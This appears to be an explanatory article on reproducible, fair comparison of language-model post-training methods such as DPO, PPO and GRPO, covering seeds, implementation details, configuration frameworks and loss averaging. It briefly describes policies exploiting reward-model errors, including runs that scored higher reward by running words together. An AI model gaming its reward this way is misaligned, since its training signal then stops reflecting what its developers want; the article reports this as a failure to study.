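# Reproducible and fair comparison of alignment training methods: frameworks, configurations and hyperparameters

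## What a comparison of training methods claims and what can make it false

Pretraining teaches a large language model to predict text. Developers then train it further to shape its behaviour, for example so that it follows instructions or declines to help with a poisoning. This second phase, called post-training, includes supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. New methods appear quickly. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) counted 1,598 papers between January 2025 and June 2026 that propose a general reinforcement learning method for language models.

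Such proposals usually come with a comparison, which in alignment research often concludes that "method A gives a safer model than method B". The evidence is typically two training runs from the same starting model and a set of test prompts on which A's model gave fewer harmful answers. The researcher has observed a difference between two models. The conclusion also implies that the choice of method caused this difference, which follows only if nothing else that matters differed between the runs.

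Many other things can differ between the runs of A and B. A run's configuration is every setting that determines it, including defaults nobody changed, and A may have had the better learning rate. A's implementation may include a normalisation step that B's lacks and that neither paper mentions. The backend, the software that carries out the computation, can also differ, and two backends can produce different updates from the same settings. Each run also draws random numbers, which a seed fixes, and one seed may happen to give a better result than another. Finally, the scores depend on which judge marked the answers and whether that judge gives higher marks to longer ones.

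Confounding occurs when a second cause varies along with the one under study, so that the data are not enough to separate their effects. It can hide a real advantage as easily as it can create a false one. The seed differs somewhat from the other items because its effect averages out over enough repetitions. A default that favours A does so in every repetition, so running fifty seeds narrows the error bar without removing the bias.

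### The parts of a post-training run

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to predict those answers token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). From this point on, researchers use reinforcement learning terms and call the model a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

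Demonstrations are expensive, and as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The next stage therefore works from comparisons. Annotators see two responses and mark the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. A reward model, which is commonly the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number, learns to assign each response a reward $r(x,y)$ such that

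$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. It depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the preference probabilities. For math problems, a program that checks the answer can supply the reward instead.

A policy that chases the learned reward without restraint tends to drift into text on which the reward model is unreliable, and to exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model:

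$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on divergence. The whole pipeline, from demonstrations through reward model to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The classic algorithm for its last stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

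### Two methods in formulas

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised objective above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can cheaply compute $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses. But it depends on the prompt alone, and so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, which is all the Bradley-Terry model requires. Write $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a response, which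 measures how far training has raised or lowered its probability. Substituting, and putting the policy under training in place of the optimal one, yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference.

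The parameter $\beta$ again sets the penalty for diverging from the reference model. For $\sigma$ to reach 0.9 on a preference pair, the term inside it must reach about 2.2, so the two log-ratios must differ by 22 when $\beta = 0.1$ and by 44 when $\beta = 0.05$. Halving $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move twice as far before the loss falls to the same value. The reference model matters too. Where no SFT model was available, Rafailov and colleagues made one by training on the preferred responses. The statement "We used DPO" therefore leaves at least $\beta$ and the reference model unspecified, and either could change a safety score.

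Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, belongs to the reinforcement learning branch. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and credits a response with an advantage to the extent that it beats the prediction. GRPO drops the second network. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and measures each against its siblings:

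$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ their standard deviation.

Suppose eight responses to a mathematics problem, two of them right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one of −0.58. If all eight are right, the numerators vanish and the prompt teaches nothing. The full objective, as *Mixing Expert Knowledge (2026)*, a paper on training a model for the game of Go, prints it in slightly different notation, is

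$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t} g_{i,t}\Big], \qquad g_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

The outer sum runs over the responses in the group and the inner sum over the $L_i$ tokens of response $i$, so $g_{i,t}$ is the contribution of a single token. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the slightly older policy that generated the response. The clipped ratio $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is $\rho_{i,t}$ limited to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Clipping limits how much a single batch can change the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making a token in a good response more likely stops improving the objective once the token is 1.2 times as likely as it was under $\pi_{\text{old}}$,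 and making a token in a bad response less likely stops improving it once the token is 0.8 times as likely. The factor $1/L_i$ averages over the tokens of each response, which is one of several ways to aggregate the loss.

Even with this formula, the name GRPO does not fully specify the method. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO (2026)* presents the algorithm without the KL term, and Pan found that TRL, a widely used training framework, sets the KL coefficient to zero by default. The standard deviation $s$ is also ambiguous, because PyTorch divides by $G-1$ by default when it computes a variance, while TensorFlow's corresponding function divides by $G$. In the example of eight responses, a right answer gets an advantage of 1.62 under the first convention and 1.73 under the second.

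### Three things "reproducible" can mean

Someone who sets out to reproduce a comparison may want any of three results, and they call for different work.

The narrowest form of reproducibility is that a rerun with identical code, data, configuration, seed and hardware produces an identical model. An engineer needs this to tell whether one changed line altered a training curve, and an auditor needs it to check that a released model came from the stated configuration. Randomness has several sources, and *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2018)* examines individual sources in isolation, whereas earlier studies had looked at the seed's aggregate effect. An exact rerun is weak support for a claim about methods, though, because it repeats any advantage the first run got from a lucky seed.

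A broader goal is to reproduce the result within noise. Rerunning the same code and settings with different seeds should give about the same gap between A and B. This supports only the claim that A beat B in this implementation with these settings.

The broadest level of reproducibility is reaching the same conclusion with a different implementation. Another group uses other software and its own sensible settings, gets different absolute scores, and still finds A ahead. The claim "Method A gives a safer model than method B" requires this level because it isn't limited to a particular framework or settings. Researchers often make claims this broad when their evidence supports only the level below. A claim about one finished model, for example that it refused 97 per cent of a given set of prompts, requires only that others can repeat the scoring, not the training.

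Numerical identity is the strictest of the three tests, but passing it is no evidence of passing the other two. A conclusion can also hold in five frameworks even if no run in any of them repeats exactly.

### Seeds and codebases in deep reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into these problems before language models were their main subject, when the standard testbeds were Atari games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017; final version 2018) used simulated robots to test how much results depended on things other than the algorithm.

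In their best-known experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. They then split the ten runs into two sets of five and averaged each. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant in a t-test averaged over training ($t = -9.09$, $p = 0.0016$). Ten runs allow 126 such splits and the paper reports one, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often. It was still worrying, because every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review had used five seeds or fewer, as *How Many Random Seeds? (2018)* notes.

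Their comparison of codebases is more directly relevant to the claim about methods A and B. With the same hyperparameters and five seeds each, the original TRPO code reached an average return of 1,939 on HalfCheetah, a second implementation reached 834, and a third, in OpenAI's Baselines library, reached 205. The Baselines implementation of PPO reached 2,201. A researcher who took both algorithms from Baselines would have reported that PPO beats TRPO by about 2,000 points. With the original TRPO code, PPO's lead is 262 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference.

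A comparison can also be unfair when both methods use the same configuration, because that configuration may suit one better than the other. When Henderson and colleagues replaced the policy network's two layers of 64 units with layers of 400 and 300, PPO's return on HalfCheetah fell to −1,180, while the original TRPO code still reached 1,791. They suggest that PPO may need a different learning rate or clipping range with a large network.

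### How much of PPO's lead belonged to PPO

Henderson and colleagues had shown that implementations differ. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues investigated which of these differences affected results, and their study design still serves as a model. TRPO limits each update by constraining the KL divergence between successive policies. PPO instead uses a clipping rule that takes less computation, and its inventors had reported better results. Engstrom and colleagues compared the code and found nine features besides clipping that were in the standard PPO implementation but not in the TRPO baselines. These included scaling the rewards by a running standard deviation, shrinking the learning rate over time, and a special initialisation of the network. The PPO paper mentioned the nine features barely or not at all. None of them depends on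 clipping, and all of them can be added to TRPO with light adaptation.

That allowed a two-by-two design in which each algorithm was tested with and without the extra features. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for every cell on three simulated robots. The upper rows of the table below give the agents' mean rewards, and the lower rows give the differences calculated from them, PPO minus TRPO.

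| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| *Difference, PPO with, TRPO without* | +501 | +470 | +220 |
| *Difference, both with* | +242 | +47 | −224 |
| *Difference, both without* | −56 | +99 | +88 |

The first row of differences compares the two standard implementations as downloaded, and PPO scores higher on all three robots. When both algorithms have the extra features, PPO's lead halves on one robot, nearly disappears on another and becomes a deficit on the third. PPO without clipping but with the extra features scored higher on all three robots than PPO with clipping but without those features, even though clipping was supposed to be PPO's innovation.

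Engstrom and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that the core algorithm seems to have no significant impact once the features are held fixed. On Walker2d, PPO is ahead in the full versions and the 95 per cent intervals do not overlap. On Humanoid, the two bare versions also differ clearly. The design is also flawed because the researchers took PPO's extra features as they stood in OpenAI's code, but for TRPO they searched over combinations of them and added a schedule for the KL constraint. That wider search may partly explain TRPO's win on Humanoid. The numbers do support the weaker claim that, on each robot, the largest effect of the features was greater than the largest effect of the algorithm.

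In ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), Shengyi Huang and co-authors list what it takes to match the standard PPO implementation exactly: 13 core details, 9 for Atari games, 9 for robots, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for a special kind of action. One of the core details is a small constant in Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes. The code set it to $10^{-5}$, while PyTorch's default is $10^{-8}$. The PPO paper did not mention this value, and the code gave users no option to change it. Scores also varied between versions of the official code. On the game Breakout, the original paper's code scored 275, a revision that the maintainers benchmarked in October 2018 scored 114, and the last revision, from January 2020, scored 409 when Huang and his co-authors ran it. Their table of results from other libraries also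 shows wide differences, but those runs used different training lengths and numbers of seeds, so the differences can't be attributed to implementation alone.

### The same problems in language models

The robot experiments trained small networks from scratch, but a language model starts post-training with most of its abilities in place, so the magnitudes from those experiments may not apply to it. Huang examined whether the same problem occurs in language models through two reproductions of OpenAI's early RLHF work.

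For Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 TensorFlow code in PyTorch. They set Adam's constant $\varepsilon$ to the same value in both, but the updates still differed because the two libraries apply it differently. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of gradient size plus $\varepsilon$. TensorFlow adds $\varepsilon$ unchanged, while PyTorch in effect adds $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$, where $t$ counts the steps and $\beta_2$ (unrelated to the KL coefficient) is a decay rate. With the usual $\beta_2 = 0.999$, that is about 3 per cent of $\varepsilon$ at the first step, so PyTorch's early updates are larger. After two epochs on identical prompts, responses and rewards, the PyTorch policy had moved about six times as far from its starting point in approximate KL divergence, and clipping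 had occurred 4.4 times as often. A TensorFlow-style Adam written for PyTorch brought both figures back to nearly the original values, which is strong evidence that the backend caused the difference. Performance was roughly the same for the small GPT-2 model, but the larger GPT-2 XL showed much bigger spikes in KL divergence, up to 17.5 with one seed.

An exact match was impossible anyway because part of OpenAI's data had been corrupted or lost. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a later version of the same post published on ICLR Blogposts, reports that the group substituted similar public datasets and still obtained nearly identical learning curves. By the standards set out above, this is at best a reproduction within noise, which was good enough for the purpose.

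In the second, larger reproduction, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using four seeds at each size and the same learning rate throughout. They documented 25 implementation details and published the failed runs with the rest. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. Two of the 1-billion runs failed. Their KL divergence rose to around 50 and 85, and they achieved a *higher* penalised reward than the others, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. The policies had learned to run words together without spaces. Someone who trained only one 1-billion model could have got one of these runs and concluded that PPO does not work or, from the training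 reward alone, that it works unusually well.

The study also compares DPO with an ordinary reward model as ways to learn from preferences. Huang and colleagues trained both with the same hyperparameters and data order, then checked how often each ranked held-out pairs as the annotators had. DPO did worse at all three model sizes and across all four seeds, so seeds and data order cannot explain the difference. The choice of $\beta = 0.05$ might explain it, since they reused that value from the PPO runs, and they list it among the possible causes.

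Scoring can also create an apparent difference. When Huang and colleagues turned on reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, the judge's preference for the resulting summaries fell. But the summaries had also become shorter, and the judge tended to prefer longer ones. Among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well, whereas PPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning held at every length. The choice of padding token, which fills short texts up to a common length, can affect a comparison in the same way. Many developers reuse the end-of-text token for padding. Training then ignores that token, and the model may never learn to stop. If the judge favours longer text, the effect of this setting could be mistaken for a difference between methods.

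## Writing down the whole configuration

To show that two runs differed only in the method, a researcher needs a record of every setting, including the values that the software filled in. Few researchers set Adam's constant or the padding token themselves, so a methods section that lists only the settings they chose will usually omit both. Most training frameworks now build the full record from a typed configuration, which declares each setting as a field with a name, a type and usually a default. The software checks the values before training starts.

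### From declared fields to a saved run

A typed configuration begins as a few lines of code. In Python it might look like this:

```python
@dataclass
class TrainingSettings:
    learning_rate: float = 1e-6
    beta: float = 0.1
    seed: int = 42
```

Each line inside the class declares one field. The field `learning_rate` should hold a decimal number, which Python calls a float, and defaults to 0.000001. The three defaults come from Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, which lists them for DPO in TRL. TRL's real configuration class has well over a hundred fields.

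Researchers put an experiment's settings in a separate text file, commonly in YAML or TOML, and change individual values on the command line when they start a run. In TRL, according to Hugging Face's *Scripts Utilities*, values in the file replace the defaults, and values on the command line replace those in the file. Suppose the file sets a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and someone types $10^{-5}$ on the command line for a quick test. The run uses $10^{-5}$, but the file that later goes into the paper's repository still lists $5\times10^{-5}$.

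For this reason, the record to keep is the resolved configuration, the full list of values after all the merging. In Prime Intellect's prime-rl framework, each launch saves the launch command and one file of final values per process in a numbered folder. A dry run writes the same files without training, so researchers can check two methods' files against each other line by line before starting either run. Any difference that isn't part of the methods themselves is a possible confounder. OpenDILab's LightRFT framework has a function that prints which values the user changed and which are defaults.

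The settings a user types are usually a small part of the full configuration. In *Add files using upload-large-folder tool*, a public upload of runs with verl (another widely used framework), one run's overrides file has 37 lines and its resolved configuration has 648.

Even a complete list of values does not determine what the code does with them. For example, Adam's constant had different effects in TensorFlow and PyTorch. The saved copy therefore also needs a commit hash to identify the exact state of the training code, a lock file to list the exact version of every installed package, and a revision to identify the exact version of each hosted model or dataset.

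Researchers can easily lose track of software versions. AlignTune is a toolkit from Lexsi Labs that offers one interface to TRL and to Unsloth, a faster training library. Its page on the Python Package Index offers release 0.1.7 with a cryptographic hash for each file, so anyone can check that they have the same code. But the citation entry Lexsi Labs asks researchers to copy gives the version as 0.0.0. Two laboratories can also meet the stated requirements, Python 3.12 or later and PyTorch 2.0 or later, with quite different installations.

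### What AlignTune's example file leaves open

Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who built AlignTune, treat the configuration as part of the experiment. Their toolkit has one configuration class for supervised fine-tuning and another for reinforcement learning and DPO. A validator checks that required fields are present, estimates memory use and warns about likely mistakes. Their paper also includes a YAML file with 19 settings for a DPO run, which they call a sketch. The table lists the file's main settings, and some it omits, beside TRL's current defaults.

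| Setting | AlignTune's example file | TRL's default |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | none |
| Data | 100 samples of HH-RLHF | none |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Training length | 100 steps | 3 epochs |
| Batch size per device | 4 | 8 |
| Seed | not set | 42 |
| Optimiser | not set | AdamW |
| Learning-rate schedule | not set | linear decay, no warm-up |
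| Precision | not set | 32-bit weights, bfloat16 arithmetic |
| Chat template | "auto" | the model's own, for conversational data |
| Model and data revision | not set | latest available |

The last column applies only if AlignTune passes nothing to TRL for that field. AlignTune may set its own default, and the file alone doesn't show whether it does. For example, Lyngkhoi and colleagues report a cosine schedule with 100 warm-up steps for a different DPO experiment, on the phi-2 model. In their caption, they seem to attribute this schedule to library defaults, although TRL's default is linear. The shape of the decay may matter little, since without warm-up both schedules average half the peak rate. The warm-up could matter a great deal. It took up a fifth of the 500 steps in the phi-2 experiment, but it would take up all 100 steps in the example file, and the learning rate would still be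 rising when training stopped.

Numerical precision can determine whether a training step changes a weight at all. TRL loads weights in 32-bit format by default, whereas loading them directly with Hugging Face's Transformers library uses the format in the model's configuration, which for Qwen3 is the 16-bit format bfloat16. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. Adam typically moves a weight by roughly the learning rate in one step, here 0.00005. This is less than half the gap, so the weight rounds back to its old value unless the optimiser keeps a 32-bit copy. Two runs with the same learning rate could therefore differ greatly in how far they move from the starting model. The choice of optimiser has a similar but smaller effect, because some memory-saving versions of AdamW store their running averages in 8 bits.

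With TRL's defaults, which turn off dropout, the seed mainly determines the order of the preference pairs. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between responses, has about 160,000 training pairs, and the file specifies 100 of them. If AlignTune picks those at random instead of taking the first 100, the seed also determines which pairs the model is trained on.

The "auto" setting for the chat template hides text that becomes part of every prompt. A chat template turns a conversation into the single string that the model reads, with markers for each speaker's turn. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* uses the template of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, an older relative of the model in the file, as its example. If a conversation has no system message, this template adds one describing the model as a helpful assistant. A model trained with that message and tested without it may behave differently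 from one that gets it both times. The template may also play no part in training. HH-RLHF stores its dialogues as plain text with the labels "Human" and "Assistant", whereas TRL applies a template to data in its own conversational format. Unless AlignTune converts the dialogues first, the model learns from transcripts that are formatted differently from the prompts in a later chat test.

The owner of a model or dataset can change its contents without changing its name. TRL lets researchers pin the model by passing a revision to the loading function. Its dataset settings have no revision field, so researchers have to pin the data in their own loading code or keep a copy with a checksum. They should also check the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and carries the chat template. Unless the researcher supplies a tokenizer, TRL's trainer loads one separately by the model's name, so pinning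 the weights does not necessarily pin the template.

Two more gaps are easier to overlook because the file contains related settings. The batch size is four *per device*, but the file doesn't give the number of devices. In 100 steps, one GPU processes 400 pairs, or four passes over the 100 samples, while eight GPUs in parallel process 3,200 pairs, or 32 passes.

The other gap is in the length limits. The file allows 512 tokens for the prompt, 512 for the response and 512 for the whole sequence. A 400-token prompt with a 300-token response is within the first two limits but exceeds the third. TRL's current DPO configuration has only a total limit and keeps the start of the sequence, so it would cut the last 188 tokens of the response. If a rejected response turns harmful only in those tokens, DPO would train on it without the harmful part.

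Lyngkhoi and colleagues describe the appendix to their benchmarks as exact, but it lists the seed for the DPO experiment as "Default". They also report two different sets of settings for a wealth-management assistant. The code example uses rank-6 adapters (small trainable matrices added to a frozen model), an effective batch of 4 on one GPU and 500 steps. The appendix gives rank 16, a batch of 16 and three epochs. The code may be meant only as an illustration, but anyone who ran it would train a different model from the one in the appendix. A resolved configuration saved with the trained model would show which settings were used.

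### Where frameworks keep their defaults

TRL and AlignTune declare their settings in dataclasses, the kind of Python class shown above. AReaL, another reinforcement learning framework, does the same, as its *Configurations* reference shows. Dataclasses keep the defaults together in code and the experiment's file short, but that file is hard to interpret without the matching version of the code.

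verl's main approach is to keep defaults in files. It uses Hydra, a library that assembles one configuration from many YAML files. PSRL's *Configuration*, written for another framework that uses Hydra, explains the attraction: a researcher can replace a whole group of settings at once, for instance to change the distributed-training backend, and one value can refer to another so that the two always agree. The arrangement also makes values harder to find. Li, Yin and colleagues compiled their own guide to verl's parameters because, they complain, Hydra had left them scattered through the framework and the official documentation lacked updates. In a proposal to add typed classes on top of the files, verl's developers point users to an automatically generated file that holds the full default configuration in one place.

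NVIDIA took the use of configuration files further in its NeMo RL framework, then partly reversed course. For release 0.6.0, NVIDIA's *Design and Philosophy* forbids defaults in code, with limited exceptions, because they make it hard to trace where a value came from. For example, code may not substitute 32 when the number of prompts per step is missing. Under that rule, the YAML file is close to a resolved configuration by itself. For release 0.7.0, the document moves the defaults of new user-facing settings into classes built with Pydantic, a Python library that checks values when a program loads them. The example YAML files then serve as documentation. Older settings still follow the previous convention during the migration. Each default must still be defined in exactly one place, never at the point of use.

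prime-rl also uses Pydantic, with TOML files on top. It accepts several files and merges them from left to right, so a researcher can keep one base file for both methods and a small second file for each. Lists are an exception to the merging. A second file that names one extra test environment replaces the base file's whole list of environments, unless the researcher writes out all of them again.

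Engineers disagree about which design is best. In a November 2025 torchforge discussion of a proposal by felipemello1 (2025), one commenter called YAML with Hydra or its companion library OmegaConf "the lesser of all evils", and rated dataclasses as the safest option but harder to read and more disruptive to the code. These judgements are based on experience, not measurements. For comparing methods, where the defaults are kept seems to matter less than whether the framework writes out the merged configuration, since any of these designs can produce a complete record.

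The order in which settings override each other can cause trouble too. In Twinkle's CLI, environment variables override the built-in defaults, and the YAML file overrides both. A variable left over from an earlier project can therefore fill any field that the file omits, so two machines with the same file can run different experiments. In rLLM, a backend's own settings can override those shared by all backends, so changing only the shared learning rate may have no effect on one of them.

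A researcher also cannot safely copy values between frameworks by matching field names. Trinity-RFT's *Align configuration with veRL* maps verl's `train_batch_size` to a field called `batch_size`, while Trinity-RFT's own `train_batch_size` corresponds to verl's `ppo_mini_batch_size`. Copying the value of 1,024 that verl's *Config Explanation* gives for `train_batch_size` into the Trinity-RFT field of the same name would therefore set the mini-batch size instead.

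### Mistakes that validation can catch

A misspelt field is the simplest case. Suppose method B's file contains `learning_rte` with the intended value of $5\times10^{-5}$. By default, TRL's parser stops at an unknown name. So does prime-rl, which also rejects the old names of renamed fields. A more permissive loader would ignore the line. B would then train at TRL's default learning rate, a fiftieth of the intended one, and would appear to learn very little.

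NVIDIA has NeMo RL's new classes accept unknown keys so that older files, with obsolete or user-defined entries, still load. As a result, a misspelt optional field can probably go unnoticed. Rejecting unknown keys has drawbacks too, but in a controlled comparison an error message does much less harm than a wasted run or, worse, published results from a misconfigured one.

PyYAML, the usual Python library for YAML, can also read numbers as text. It reads `5e-5` as text but `5.0e-5` as a number, because it requires a decimal point in scientific notation. AlignTune's file avoids the problem by using `0.00005`. Declaring the field as a float in a Python dataclass does not help by itself, because dataclasses don't enforce types. Pydantic does enforce them, and by default it converts the text `5e-5` to a number and rejects a word such as `fast`.

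Command-line overrides can cause similar errors. In the Kempner Institute's *CLI overrides*, the loader tries to read each value as a Python literal and keeps it as text if that fails. Lower-case `false` is not a Python literal, and Python treats any non-empty text as true. Unless a later step converts the text, setting an option to `false` would switch it on.

Some values are valid separately but not together, and a validator needs an explicit rule for each case. TRL can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once before training to save memory, and it can also update the reference model periodically during training. Using both options would leave the stored log-probabilities out of date after the first update, and Hugging Face lists the combination as unsupported. Another rule rejects the EXO variant of the DPO loss when label smoothing is zero.

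### Mistakes that pass every check

A type check would accept a learning rate of 0.5 because it is a valid float. A rule could limit the range, but no fixed range separates sensible values from those that put a method at a disadvantage. Hugging Face suggests about $10^{-5}$ for DPO with adapters and less when training all the weights. AlignTune's example uses five times the adapter value and does not mention adapters. That may suit a 100-step demonstration, but only trial runs could show whether it suits a comparison.

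Software can also accept a field without using it. In TRL, `ref_model_mixup_alpha` controls how the reference model is blended with the current policy, but only if the researcher has turned on reference updates. Someone who tried five values with updates off would get five equivalent runs and might report that the method is insensitive to the setting. AlignTune's wealth-management example sets both 500 steps and 50 epochs. In Transformers' trainer, a step limit overrides the number of epochs, so the epoch setting would have no effect if AlignTune passed both values to that trainer.

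Comparing two resolved configurations does not reveal every difference either, because a field's meaning can depend on another field. TRL offers IPO, a variant of DPO, through the same trainer, and switching to it changes a single line. But `beta` then sets IPO's own regularisation parameter. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap, which is 5 when `beta` is 0.1. The same `beta` of 0.1 therefore restrains the policy to a different degree under each loss.

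A resolved configuration written at the start of a run can become wrong later. verl's developers say that, for historical reasons, parts of their code change some settings during a run, including batch sizes for parallel processing. They are phasing this out, and their proposed classes require a developer to declare which fields may change. Until then, saving a second copy at the end of the run would reveal these changes.

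Lyngkhoi and colleagues write that typed classes make hyperparameters reproducible. PyTorch's documentation for TorchRL, its reinforcement learning library, goes further and says that others can reproduce results from a shared file by running the same command. But the same file can give different results if the package versions, data revisions or number of GPUs differ. AlignTune's experiments compare TRL with Unsloth, not typed with untyped configurations, so they provide no evidence about typing. The argument for typing is that a strict loader would stop particular errors, such as the misspelt learning rate. To learn how often such errors change a published ranking, someone would have to rerun published comparisons from their original files and check the resolved values against those in the papers.

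## When the same algorithm name hides different settings

Implementations called GRPO can differ in more than the KL term and the standard deviation. In TRL, one trainer class offers at least seven versions of the GRPO loss, and the default has changed twice since January 2025. Some versions differ only in a divisor, but that is enough to change how long a model's answers become, which matters if the judge favours long ones.

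### Three ways to average the loss

The software has to reduce GRPO's per-token contributions $g_{i,t}$ to one number. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives formulas for three ways of doing so, which amount to maximising one of the following:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{response}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} g_{i,t}, \qquad \mathcal{J}_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j L_j}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} g_{i,t}, \qquad \mathcal{J}_{\text{constant}} = \frac{1}{G\,L_{\max}}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} g_{i,t}.$$

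The response mean averages within each response and then across responses, as in the original GRPO. The token mean averages over all tokens together and comes from DAPO, a training recipe published in March 2025. The constant divisor comes from Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), published the same month. Hugging Face recommends setting the constant $L_{\max}$ to the maximum response length.

Suppose a group has two responses, a correct one of 10 tokens with advantage +1 and an incorrect one of 100 tokens with advantage −1. Under the response mean, each token has a weight of $1/(2\times10)$ in the correct response and $1/(2\times100)$ in the incorrect one. Under the token mean, all 110 tokens have the same weight. The last row of the table uses TRL's default limit of 256 tokens as the constant.

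| Rule | Weight per token, short right answer | Weight per token, long wrong answer | Total weight, short answer | Total weight, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response mean | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token mean | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Constant divisor | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The absolute sizes matter less than the ratios, because Adam largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. The response mean looks fair, since each answer has half of the total weight, but it distorts what the model learns about length. To see why, leave out clipping and the KL penalty. The gradients of a response's token log-probabilities add up to the gradient of the whole response's log-probability, so

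$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{response}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

This is an ordinary policy gradient in which each response's advantage is divided by its length. Two wrong answers of 10 and 100 tokens, each with advantage −1, have effective advantages of −0.1 and −0.01. Training penalises the short one ten times as strongly, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones. The net effect on average length depends on the mix of right and wrong answers and on how much lengths vary within each group.

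With the constant divisor, the factor in front of each gradient is proportional to $A_i$ and does not depend on the response's length. The token mean falls in between. All responses in a batch share the same divisor, but a long response makes that divisor larger. If a batch holds only one right answer of 10 tokens and one wrong answer, the factor is 1/20 when the wrong answer has 10 tokens and 1/110 when it has 100, a ratio of 5.5. With another 10,000 tokens from other responses, the two factors differ by less than 1 per cent. This is why Hugging Face describes the token mean as reducing the length bias without removing it.

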